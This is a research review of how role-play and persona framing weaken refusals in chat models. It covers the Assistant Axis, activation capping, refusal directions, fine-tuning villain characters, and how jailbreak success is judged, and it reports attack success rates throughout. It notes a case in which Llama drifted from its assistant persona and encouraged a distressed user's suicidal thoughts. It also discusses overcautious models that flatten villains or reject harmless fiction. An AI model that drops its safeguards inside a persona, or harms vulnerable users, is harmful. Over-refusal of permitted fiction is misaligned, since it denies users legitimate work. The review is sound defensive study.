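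A model fresh from pre-training only continues text. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe how a developer can turn it into a chatbot by giving it the opening of a script that introduces a helpful assistant and includes some sample dialogue. The user then writes one part and the model writes the other, and the most likely next line is whatever such an assistant would say. On this account, the model plays the assistant in the same way that it would play any other character.

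The script begins with a short description of the chatbot's character, and every exchange adds to it. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the conversation can extend or overwrite the original character, so a user can, deliberately or not, lead the chatbot into a part its developers never intended. The model has many parts to draw on because its training text includes novels, screenplays and biographies, along with their familiar plots.

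"Role play with large language models" compares the chatbot to an improviser because it doesn't settle on a character in advance. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a chatbot that agrees to think of an object doesn't actually choose one. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and if the player regenerates the final reveal, it may name a different object that also fits. The character it plays is likewise defined only by the text so far.

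Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) developed this idea at Anthropic in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant persona. Part of their evidence comes from models that researchers trained to write insecure code. Some of these models later expressed a wish to harm people, although none of the training examples did. Marks and colleagues explain that a malicious person might write security holes nobody asked for, so the training made the assistant more like such a person. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the wider change disappeared, because writing it on request suggests only obedience.

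If this view is right, refusing is largely a trait of the assistant persona, and whether a model refuses should depend on whose lines it is writing. It might still refuse when playing a hero but stop refusing when playing a villain, as happened in most of the models tested with fictional characters. The view also suggests that a character becomes harder to dislodge as its lines accumulate, because each line is further evidence about who is speaking.

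### How much the view explains

Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models without post-training and say it is unclear how well the role-play metaphor applies after it. Marks and colleagues think the metaphor still applies fairly well but are unsure how complete it is. They describe a range of views. At one end, the model has aims of its own and uses the assistant as a mask. At the other, the model is a neutral simulator, and any aims belong to the characters. In between, a simple learned mechanism might determine which character the model plays.

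They also raise the possibility that the model is simulating a whole story in which the assistant is one of the characters. If so, a plot about a decent assistant who becomes corrupted could lead to harmful behavior even if nothing in the assistant's personality suggested it.

Some evidence suggests that safety training also affects what a model writes outside the assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide whether the model got a harmless task or a harmful one. The model continued the message with the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, its pre-trained counterpart typically gave the two results about equal probability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed the subject every time the researchers gave it the opening of a document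 about producing a biological weapon, although the text had no assistant in it.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal belongs to one character and disappears with it. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations, including that some of the assistant's traits carry over into every character the model plays. They also cite research that found a few internal features that exist only after post-training, some of them related to refusal. A model might therefore still refuse some requests in any role, though how many probably varies between models.

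### Finding the assistant among other characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant persona inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. (Lindsey also worked on this paper, and Marks and colleagues cite it in support of their view, so it isn't independent of their work.) The researchers drew up 275 roles, including lawyers, reviewers, pirates and ghosts. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers. The questions were designed to reveal a personality. One, for instance, asked what the character thinks of people who take credit for others' work.

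The researchers discarded answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, then averaged the hidden states over the remaining answers for each role. This made each role a point in the same space, and the researchers looked for the direction along which the points differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The default assistant was about 3% of the range from the consultant end.

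They then defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average hidden state of the default assistant minus the average for all the roles the model had fully adopted. An answer's position along this axis indicates how much the model is operating as the assistant.

The axis seems to exist before post-training creates the assistant. When Lu and colleagues steered two pre-trained models along it, the models described their own purpose more as therapists and consultants would. Post-training may have built the assistant mostly from helpful human characters that the model had learned in pre-training.

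Steering also changed how completely the chatbots took on roles. When the researchers told Qwen it was a debugger and asked its name, it said it was Qwen, a large language model. After they steered it away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering could produce mystical, theatrical prose.

### Which conversations cause drift

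Lu and colleagues next examined how the model's position changes during a conversation. They had other AI models play users in four settings: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. In each setting, each of the three chatbots had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns with each model playing a user.

The chatbots stayed within the assistant's usual range when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, even though nobody was attempting a jailbreak. The researchers call this persona drift. In a separate case, Llama gradually became less assistant-like while talking to a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

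Within each setting, the model's drift depended on the kind of message. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept it close to the assistant persona. Messages that disclosed emotional vulnerability, pressed the model about its inner life or asked it to write in a particular voice moved it away. A request for help with a story may therefore cause little drift compared with a request to speak as one of its characters. None of the four settings was extended role-play, so these results are only partial evidence about narrative jailbreaks.

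### Distance from the assistant and harmful answers

A model can move away from the assistant without becoming dangerous, so Lu and colleagues tested how distance from the assistant relates to harmful answers. In the first turn, they gave the model one of the 275 roles and an unrelated question. In the second, they asked one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first answer was from the assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance therefore accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers (the correlation squared).

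Much of the remaining variation presumably depends on who the character is. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Answers near the assistant's end of the axis very rarely led to harm. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model that leaves the assistant persona can take on harmful traits but doesn't always do so.

The researchers also tried ready-made jailbreaks that tell a model to play someone likely to comply. These produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they asked the same kinds of question without a jailbreak. Steering the models towards the assistant reduced harmful answers considerably. Refusals rose only slightly, because the models usually gave a harmless answer instead.

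### Limiting the movement

Constant steering pushes a model towards the assistant even when it is already there. Lu and colleagues therefore designed a gentler edit called activation capping, which acts only when the model has moved too far:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the hidden state, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose h has only two numbers, v is (1, 0), and τ is 2. A state of (3, 1) has position 3, which is above the minimum, so it stays the same. A state of (0.5, 3) has position 0.5, which is 1.5 too low, so the edit moves it to (2, 3). The second number, which might represent the subject of the conversation, doesn't change.

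The researchers set the minimum near the assistant's average position and applied the edit in several neighbouring layers of Qwen and Llama. With the best settings, harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. Scores didn't fall on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few rose slightly.

A 60% reduction from the original rates would leave roughly a quarter to a third of these attacks working. The researchers also chose the settings using the same jailbreaks and ability tests that produced these results, so the results might be a little worse on new ones. None of the four ability tests measured fiction or role-play, the abilities most likely to suffer when a model can't move far from the assistant persona. In one example, the capped Qwen still accepted the role of a shady information broker but redirected or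 refused the unethical requests. That is encouraging, but one conversation isn't enough to judge how well a capped model would write a convincing villain.

All three models are older and smaller than the leading ones, and none used a reasoning mode in these tests. A single direction is also a crude summary of a personality, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. A developer needs access to the model's hidden states to apply the edit, so a business couldn't add it to a chatbot it rents from another company.

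### Persona directions and refusal

The Assistant Axis measures how far a model is from its default character, not how willing it is to refuse. Zhong and Li (2026) compared the two in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. They also computed a direction for a compliant persona from instructions telling the model to be compliant or the opposite.

The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. The refusal direction was nearly at right angles to the Assistant Axis in both models, with similarities of −0.12 and −0.06. The compliant direction was also nearly at right angles to the axis, and only weakly opposed to the refusal direction (−0.18 and −0.28). So a model's tendency to refuse and its resemblance to the assistant could in principle change independently.

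Even so, steering towards the compliant persona cut Llama's refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. Most of the lost refusals didn't become useful answers, since 56.2% of the replies were incoherent or otherwise degenerate and 42.2% bypassed the refusal. Qwen's refusal rate fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

Zhong and Li argue that the model still forms a signal to refuse, but the persona stops that signal from reaching the answer. If so, the failure happens later than the one Chowdhury and colleagues found within a single prompt, where the harm signal was lost at the start of the answer. When Zhong and Li strengthened refusal in an early layer, Llama's refusal rate barely rose, to 2.6%. Strengthening it in two later layers raised the rate to 65.5%.

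The researchers' most striking result was that removing the compliant direction at layer 20 restored Llama's refusals to 96.8%. This is less informative than it seems, because they had added the direction at the same layer, so the removal mostly cancelled the addition. Removing it at layer 22 is a better test, because the model had processed the addition for two layers by then. That restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there had no effect.

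In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) examined how role-play and refusal interact in models with different architectures. Most chatbots are transformers, which use attention to look back at earlier tokens. Some other models instead carry forward a running summary of the text, and hybrids do both. In the models that weren't pure transformers, the direction for a role-play persona pointed against refusal, while in transformers it was aligned with refusal in the main stream of hidden states that runs through the layers.

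When the persona and refusal directions oppose each other, the persona pulls the model away from refusal while a defence pushes it back. Bosco and Srinivasan tested such a defence on Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention. The defence strengthened the refusal direction when a detector flagged a prompt as harmful. This reduced the success rate of attacks that used a fictional framing from 87.0% to 16.5%, but that of persona role-play only from 81.5% to 30.0%. When the defence strengthened refusal in a single layer, 38.0% of the role-play attacks succeeded. Removing the persona direction without strengthening refusal left the role-play success rate at 79.5%, while removing it and strengthening refusal lowered the rate to 17.5%.

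The persona and the weak refusal therefore seem to need separate corrections in that model, though the researchers say the two-part fix is specific to this attack and doesn't generalise. Opposed directions also can't be the only problem, because strengthening refusal did nothing against role-play in Mistral, a transformer whose two directions were supposed to be aligned.

That alignment seems to conflict with Zhong and Li's results, in which the direction for a compliant persona pointed slightly against refusal in two transformers. But a generally compliant manner differs from a role-play persona, and a model could represent the two along different directions. Developers probably can't make every character safe by removing a single "persona direction".

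### Why length matters

After a long role-play, the transcript that a chatbot has to continue may contain dozens of lines in the character's voice and none in the assistant's. The most likely next line is another in the character's voice, and a refusal would break the story. Marks and colleagues note that models sometimes go to great lengths to stay consistent with what they have already written, and that many jailbreaks depend on this. A long story may make refusal less likely over a whole conversation, as an agreeable opening does within one reply.

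A harmful conversation is also harder to spot when it is long, as with the bread recipe revealed over several stories. The message that finally gets the model to reveal the secret might look ordinary by itself, because its meaning depends on what the story has already established.

The evidence for a cumulative effect is weaker than this explanation might suggest. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the Assistant Axis, but only about 10% of the change in position from the previous reply. They conclude that the model's position depends more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before. Long role-play might keep a model away from the assistant mainly because the user keeps sending messages that call for the character.

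A long conversation can also restore the assistant. In the information-broker example, the uncapped Qwen started far from the assistant and answered unethical requests. A series of practical questions brought it back, and it then refused the next harmful request about half the time.

A model might treat the next request differently after a long story than after a single instruction, even if its replies to both were equally far from the assistant on the axis. The drift experiments didn't measure the effect of length directly, which would require giving a model the same final request with and without the long story before it.

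*Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* (Shouqi, Nazly and colleagues, 2026) tested longer conversations with role-playing agents, which are models configured to play a character throughout. The characters were a healthcare assistant, a customer support agent and a financial adviser, each with rules such as never diagnosing a patient. Another model pressured the character for ten turns, adapting to its replies. The researchers scored how well the character kept to its role and rules, and how far its behaviour drifted.

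Mixing several kinds of pressure lowered the overall robustness score by 0.17 to 0.20 on average, compared with repeating one kind. Emotional manipulation and challenges to the character's authority were the most effective. The pattern was similar for Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude-3.5-Haiku, all now old models. This comparison doesn't show that ten turns of pressure lower robustness more than one turn does.

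The scoring is also fairly crude because it relies partly on phrases. "To be honest" can count as a sign that the model is dropping its role, and "you have" can count as a diagnosis, though a careful healthcare assistant might easily write "if you have a fever, see a doctor". But the researchers report a correlation of 0.82 between the automatic scores and human judgements, which suggests that such mistakes didn't dominate the scores.

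Drifting out of the role was the danger in that study because the characters were supposed to keep their rules, whereas in a narrative jailbreak the danger is usually that the model stays in a role without such rules. Long conversations can weaken an assigned character as well as strengthen one. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models lost track of the persona in their system prompt within a few turns because their attention to it declined. Developers can't assume that safety rules in a system prompt will work as well late in a conversation as they did at the start.

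Even a character that lasts may not displace the assistant completely. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated worlds based on books and scripts, and used interviews within the story to check that each character was still present. At every decision, they compared the character's choice with the one the same model made without the persona. In about three cases out of four, the model's default choice was one the character could have made. Where the two differed, the model tended to hold back when the character would have pressed on. The study tested choices within a plot rather than requests for dangerous information, so it doesn't show that a model that plays a villain cautiously would also withhold such information.

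## Playing a role well against refusing

A company that sells role-play wants its model to act as the character would, and a villain wouldn't refuse to discuss a crime just because the subject is harmful. A refusal interrupts the story, but a full answer may give the user real instructions. Several research teams have described this as a trade-off between safety and role fidelity, which is how closely a model's output matches its assigned character. Their results depend a good deal on how they defined safety and good role-play.

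### Villains and the questions that suit them

*The Rise of Darkness* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a game in which the Joker explains how to make a bomb. The answer advances the plot and shows the character's knowledge, but it could also help someone build a real bomb.

The researchers tested nine models on two existing benchmarks. SafetyBench measures safety with multiple-choice questions on seven subjects, including offensive language, bias, health and illegal activities. SocialBench measures role-play by testing whether a model gets its character's background right, keeps to the character's style and recalls earlier dialogue. Part of SocialBench covers the hostile social behaviour expected of villains.

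They report a trade-off in every model, but their formula would produce one from any data. If S and U are a model's average scores for safety and role-play, after adjustment to a common scale, they calculate

P_S = e^S / (e^S + e^U) and P_U = e^U / (e^S + e^U)

These proportions always add up to 1, so one can rise only when the other falls. A model that scores 0.9 on both tests and a model that scores 0.2 on both would each get 0.5 and 0.5. The formula can show which test a model did relatively better on, but not whether playing characters well made it less safe.

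Their training experiment is better evidence. The researchers classified 21 of the 95 characters in RoleBench, a collection of dialogues, as villains, including Hannibal Lecter and Freddy Krueger. They trained Llama-3-8B on about 25,000 dialogues and varied the villains' share from none to half. As that share grew, the model's scores on offensiveness and bias fell steadily, while those for role knowledge, style and hostile social behaviour rose.

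Judging by the published chart, the safety scores moved by only a few hundredths on a scale from 0 to 1. A slightly lower score on multiple-choice questions about rude language also doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become more willing to give dangerous instructions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how large the trade-off is in a narrative jailbreak.

Tang and colleagues argue that a villain is riskiest when the user's question fits the villain's own story. They call this fit risk coupling. Suppose the bakery's chatbot plays a thief who steals recipes. He has a reason to reveal his methods if the user asks how he copied the house rye, but not if the user asks about the weather. To estimate the coupling, they had GPT-4 write typical provocative questions for each villain, then measured how close a new question was to those in meaning.

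The idea is plausible, but coupling the task to the character may not be necessary for a villain to give a harmful answer. When Qin and colleagues gave villains the harmful tasks originally matched to heroes, Qwen3-32B complied as often as with the villains' own tasks.

### A remedy that lowers the performance

Tang and colleagues' remedy makes the balance between safety and role-play depend on the question. Two scoring models rate every training dialogue, one for safety and one for role-play. The model being trained learns to write both ratings before the reply. Given a new question, it predicts suitable ratings and writes a reply to match.

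The researchers then create extra examples for the villains. They draw a safety weight at random, with an average μ that depends on the coupling G:

μ = w_min + (w_max − w_min) · sig(k(G − 0.5))

Here w_min and w_max are the lowest and highest average weights, sig is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and k controls how steeply it rises. The target rating for safety is always the maximum, while the target for role-play falls as the safety weight rises.

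If the average weight can run from 0.5 to 1 and k is 6, a question with a coupling of 0.2 gets an average weight of about 0.57, which puts the role-play target 86% of the way up its range. With a coupling of 0.9, the weight is about 0.96 and the target drops to 8%. The model writes 20 replies for each example, and the researchers train it on the ones the safety scorer rates highly enough. The method therefore assumes the trade-off exists, because it aims for weaker role-play whenever a question suits the villain.

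The full remedy improved both role-play and safety in Llama-3-8B. Compared with ordinary training on the dialogues, it raised the average role-play score from 0.593 to 0.633 and the average safety score from 0.550 to 0.649. On a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters, it raised safety from 0.645 to 0.722 but lowered role-play from 0.673 to 0.644. Without the extra villain examples, both of Mistral's scores improved. The safety averages cover only offensiveness and bias.

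Three graduate students also talked to five villains played by differently trained models, then compared one another's dialogues without knowing which model had produced them. They found that the model trained with the remedy was safer and played the villains about as well. The test was small, but the judges did read complete conversations.

### What training for a part does to refusals

A developer can also create a character by fine-tuning a finished chatbot, which means training it further on that character's lines. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of the 95 RoleBench characters. (They are a different team from the Zhao and colleagues who separated harm from refusal inside models.) On average, the refusal rate for harmful requests from AdvBench fell from 98.5% to 74.8%. The role-play score, which measures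 how much a reply's wording overlaps with a reference answer, rose from 19.6 to 27.3.

Refusal rates varied with the character. The model trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer from *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused 23.5% of harmful requests, and the one trained as Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The models trained as Stephen Hawking and Queen Catherine refused 88.9% and 94.0%, respectively.

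Earlier research found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data is harmless, so some of the average fall may be unrelated to role-play. But this effect of fine-tuning wouldn't easily explain a 70-point gap between Freddy Krueger and Queen Catherine, whose models went through the same procedure, so the characters' lines themselves seem to matter.

These are refusal rates, though, and a model playing Freddy Krueger can answer without saying anything useful. The researchers also limited replies in the training data to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, which may have taught the characters to be brief. The figures therefore probably overstate how often the characters gave complete instructions.

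Zhao and colleagues designed a training method called SaRFT to preserve refusals. It starts by finding the lines in a character's training data that are most likely to weaken them. For this, the researchers compare three versions of the same chatbot: one with no system prompt, one with a description of the character, and one with the description plus instructions to behave unsafely. For each training question x and reply y, they calculate

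s_role = log(π_role(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) and s_unsafe = log(π_unsafe(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that a version gives to the reply, and "ref" is the version with no system prompt. They flag the reply if s_unsafe is larger than s_role.

Suppose the plain chatbot gives a reply a probability of 1%, the character version gives it 2% and the unsafe version gives it 4%. Then s_role is log 2, or about 0.69, and s_unsafe is log 4, or about 1.39, so SaRFT flags the reply. It still trains on the reply, but adds a penalty if the model's probabilities on flagged examples move too far from those of the original chatbot.

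The method flagged about 40% of Freddy Krueger's lines and 20% of Hawking's. In the samples the researchers read, Gaston's flagged lines were harsher and more exaggerated than his others. Hawking's flagged lines had fewer signs of his character than the rest, so for him, playing the part well and staying safe seem to go together.

The table compares SaRFT with ordinary fine-tuning for ten characters. The refusal rates are averages over three collections of harmful requests.

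| Model | Role-play score, ordinary | Role-play score, SaRFT | Refusals before fine-tuning | Refusals, ordinary | Refusals, SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 26.6 | 26.9 | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.4 | 26.3 | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28.6 | 28.7 | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

SaRFT recovered between 56% and 82% of the lost refusals with almost no change in the role-play score. ROSE, a method that adjusts the model's word choices as it writes, brought Llama's refusals back to 94.5% but kept less than half of the improvement in role-play. So how much restoring refusals harms role-play depends partly on the method, and a developer who tried only ROSE might think the two conflict more than they do.

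The role-play scores come from ordinary questions, and the refusal rates come from harmful ones. A model could do well on both by playing Gaston when asked about hunting and dropping him completely when asked about weapons. A user in the middle of a story would notice the change, but neither score would reflect it.

### When a rejection spoils the story

A refusal can disappoint a user even when the request is harmless. *RoleBreak* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied replies that don't fit a character's identity or knowledge, such as Beethoven explaining plate tectonics. Developers have tried to prevent these replies by training characters to refuse questions they shouldn't be able to answer.

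This goes wrong when the user deliberately asks a question that conflicts with the role. In one example, a user asks a model playing Beethoven about his recent symphony with Mozart, and the model replies that the two never worked together. The reply is historically correct, but the user was trying to write fan fiction. The researchers argue that users of these systems often want to add their own inventions, so they would rather see the story continue than have the character reject the premise.

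Many people write fan fiction with chatbots, so this is believable, but the study supports it with automatic scores rather than by asking users. The researchers wrote 1,013 awkward questions for 50 characters and had GPT-4 judge most aspects of the answers. GPT-3.5 gave answers that didn't fit the character 48% of the time. A method called RoleFact, which tends to make characters turn questions away, reduced this to 37%, but the score for story coherence fell from 4.13 to 3.36 out of 5. With Llama-3-8B, errors fell from 59% to 40% and coherence fell from 3.45 to 3.14.

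Their alternative, Narrator Mode, first expands the character's description into a fuller outline. When the user asks a question, it writes a short piece of plot around it, including the character's gestures and feelings. It then checks the reply against the outline and the plot, and generates a new reply if they don't match. With GPT-3.5, this reduced the errors to 36% and raised coherence slightly, to 4.21.

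In one example, a user asks a model playing the actress Zhang Ziyi for a piece of computer code. GPT-3.5 by itself cheerfully agrees to help. With RoleFact, the character says that she is an actress and recommends asking a professional. With Narrator Mode, she admits that she doesn't know programming, then proposes treating the problem like a film role that needs interpreting. Both of these last two replies withhold the code, but the Narrator Mode reply gives the user something to respond to.

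The same approach might help a model playing a villain avoid a dangerous question, but the study didn't test this because it included no harmful characters. Narrator Mode also has no safety rule of its own. It is meant to reconcile the character with whatever the user asks, so a model using it could just as easily invent a reason for the villain to answer.

### Villains who aren't villainous enough

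An overly cautious model can also make fiction worse without refusing. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models play characters at four moral levels like those in Qin and colleagues' study: moral paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed-but-good characters, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon.

The test had 200 characters at each level, taken with their scenes from works of fiction. The researchers told each model that it was an expert actor and gave it the character's profile and the scene. A language model then looked for places where the performance contradicted the character's traits and gave each one a penalty from 1 to 5. The final score was

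S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1D_m + 0.15T

where D is the total of the penalties, D_m is the largest one and T is the number of times the character speaks. A character who speaks six times and gets penalties of 2 and 3 would score 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1.

The average scores were 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed-but-good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop was between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists, so models seem to have trouble playing selfish characters even when those characters aren't villains. The total drop of 0.59 is modest. Each penalty point lowers the score by at least half a point, so if the performances were equally long, villains averaged roughly one more minor inconsistency than paragons.

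An earlier version of the study, by Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), gives the average penalties for individual traits. Among villains' negative traits, hypocrisy (3.55), deceit (3.54) and selfishness (3.52) had the highest penalties. The penalty was 3.33 for cruelty and 3.12 for bravery in moral paragons.

In one scene from a fantasy novel, for example, two scheming rulers, Maeve and Erawan, meet outside his tower, and she tries to charm her way in. Claude Opus 4.1 turned the scene into a shouting match with insults and physical threats, and its rulers were not very cunning. GLM-4.6, which had the best villain score of the 18 models, wrote a tense exchange in which neither ruler gave much away.

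Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which rewards honesty and helpfulness. They point out that Claude Opus 4.1 was among the best models for general conversation but ranked 16th at playing villains. This is suggestive, but they rely on Claude's reputation for strict safety training, and Qwen3-Max ranked last. The trait results don't fully fit the explanation either. Loyal villains had an average penalty of 3.74, higher than deceitful ones, and safety training presumably doesn't discourage loyalty. But only 23 villains were loyal, and each character has several traits, so it is hard to tell which trait raised the penalty.

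Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. They tested a model before and after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The gap in scores between moral and immoral characters grew from 4.5 to 7.6 points. The average score for immoral characters rose from 15.4 to 17.8 because the model wrote better storylines. But their score for character fidelity fell from 13.4 to 7.0, while moral characters' fidelity score rose slightly.

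This is fairly good evidence that a late stage of training can make a model worse at playing villains. It doesn't show that safety examples in particular caused this, since preference training usually covers tone and general helpfulness too.

Jun and colleagues also found lower scores for immoral characters in all five open models they tested. Scores dropped sharply when they rewrote moral characters' profiles to make the characters immoral. Changing only the motivations, or just the goals or morals within them, lowered scores by about half as much. A villain's motives therefore seem to be especially difficult for the models. One of the two tests slightly disadvantages villains because its overall score includes a mark for avoiding toxic language, but the other has no such mark and showed the same pattern.

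Over-refusal usually means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A model has a related problem if it agrees to write a deceitful queen but then makes her blunt. The user doesn't get the harmless thing they asked for, but a count of refusals wouldn't include this failure.

### Does the villain need the recipe?

Suppose a customer asks the bakery's chatbot for a story about Viktor, a former apprentice who has stolen the recipe for the house rye and wants to ruin the old baker. The bot might write that Viktor comes in at closing time, puts a loaf on the counter and offers the baker a free slice. The baker chews for a while and then sits down. Viktor tells him that nobody at the bakery thanked him in eleven years, and that his own shop opens across the road on Monday.

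Viktor has a motive and a voice, and he is fairly menacing. The reader knows he has the recipe because the old man recognises the bread, but nobody could bake the house rye from this scene. Reciting the weights and temperatures would hardly make Viktor a better villain, because he would be giving away the only thing he stole.

The judge in Yi and colleagues' study similarly gave Claude's version of Maeve the maximum penalty of 5 because she revealed where a key was too easily. A manipulative character usually has good reasons to withhold information, so holding it back can make the performance more convincing.

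Villains sometimes need to seem knowledgeable, and whether they do depends mostly on how other characters react and whether the plan works. A poisoner can frighten the reader by noticing which glass a guest picks up, without naming a substance or a dose. Technical detail adds some texture even when it is incomplete or wrong, although false details invented by a model may still be harmful.

Some of the research supports this separation. In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang and colleagues compare their own model's replies with those of models trained in more common ways. Their model's Hannibal Lecter answers a question about his crimes with a sinister cooking metaphor, while two other versions give practical details. Its Anton Chigurh, the killer from *No Country for Old Men*, is still threatening without describing violence. These are a few examples the researchers chose themselves, but they show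 that a model can stay in character while leaving out the usable information.

The same model's Joker, however, declares that he won't hurt children. This changes his character by giving him a conscience, but it doesn't remove any dangerous information. A safety method that can't distinguish this kind of change from the removal of dangerous information will make villains nicer than safety requires.

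MD-Shield, the training method that has characters refuse for reasons of their own, provides broader support. In Qin and colleagues' tests, it reduced successful attacks and slightly raised role fidelity. The SaRFT results provide weaker support because they don't measure role fidelity and safety on the same question.

In the studies of weak villains, the models' characters lacked deceit, selfishness and believable motives. A developer could improve how a model portrays all three without allowing it to reveal anything dangerous. The studies are sometimes taken as evidence that safety and good fiction must conflict, but they don't test whether a villain needs to give harmful instructions.

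Models began to play characters badly at the same point on the moral scale where Qin and colleagues found a jump in unsafe answers, the step from flawed-but-good characters to egoists. The two studies tested mostly different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model can play a villain with too little cunning and still give the user harmful information.

The conflict is harder to avoid when the character's words are themselves the harm. A convincing bigot has to say bigoted things, and removing technical details can't make his speech harmless. Tang and colleagues measured offensiveness and bias in their villain experiments, so their trade-off may hold for that kind of harm but not for dangerous instructions.

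Kind characters can also be harder to play than villains. Viktor has a reason to keep the recipe secret, but a patient teacher whose pupil asks for the exact weights doesn't. The story has to supply one, as it did when the old baker put the scales away and made the boy learn by touch. This works for a scene or two. If the customer keeps asking for the weights, each new excuse makes the teacher less believable, and the bot may eventually have to leave the story and refuse.

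## How success is measured and whether the answers work

Researchers usually report a jailbreak's strength as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge counts as answered under the attack. The judge may be a person, a language model or a short program that searches the response for apologies.

Suppose researchers put 200 harmful requests into a story frame, and the model refuses 80 of them. Of the other 120 replies, 70 answer the request and 50 contain only scenery or small talk. An expert checks the 70 answers and finds that 21 are correct and complete enough to use. The attack success rate is 60% if the judge counts everything except refusals, 35% if it counts on-topic answers, and 10.5% if it counts only answers that would work. Chowdhury and colleagues avoided part of this ambiguity by counting refusals and harmful compliance separately, but many studies report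 a single number.

The attack success rate also depends on which requests are tested. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study, in which models had answered between 31% and 52% of them without any jailbreak. Some asked for tips on adult dating apps or how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Answering these inside a story would raise the attack success rate, although a model has no good reason to refuse them.

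### Scenes that only look dangerous

A story's tone can mislead a judge, just as it can mislead a filter for alarming language. Suppose one story has Viktor force the bakery's safe and read the recipe by torchlight, but gives no quantities. In another, a bored clerk reads out yesterday's stock sheet, which lists 60 loaves of the house rye, 36 kilos of flour, 28.8 kilos of water, 9 kilos of starter and 720 grams of salt. A reader can divide these amounts by 60 to get the quantities for one loaf.

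A judge that responds to menace would flag the first story and pass the second. A judge might also make the opposite mistake and miss the stock sheet because it treats anything in a novel as harmless.

### Keyword judges, model judges and experts

The simplest judge searches each reply for common refusal phrases and counts every reply without one as a success. This works especially badly for role-play, because a character who refuses in her own voice, as MD-Shield trains models to do, probably won't use any of those phrases.

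Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, measured how much automatic judges differ from human ones. Five paid labelers rated how fully the jailbreak had worked in 1,361 replies to harmful requests, most of which used one of 17 jailbreaks. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared them with the automatic judges' scores. The last column below shows how well each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks matched the human ranking, where 1 is the same order and −1 is the reverse.

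| Judge | Average error | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The phrase search scored replies too high by almost half the scale. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks backwards, so a researcher who relied on it might have mistaken some of the least useful ones for the most dangerous.

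StrongREJECT, the researchers' own method, asks a language model whether the reply refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The last two answers run from 1 to 5, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0. A reply that doesn't refuse and gets 0.25 for specificity and 0.75 for convincingness scores 0.5. This scoring deals well with what the researchers call empty jailbreaks, in which the model agrees to help but then says nothing useful.

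But a convincing answer can still be wrong. A story with invented weights for the house rye could get full marks, because the judge has no recipe to compare it with. The version of the rubric printed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also includes an instruction to give the higher score when in doubt.

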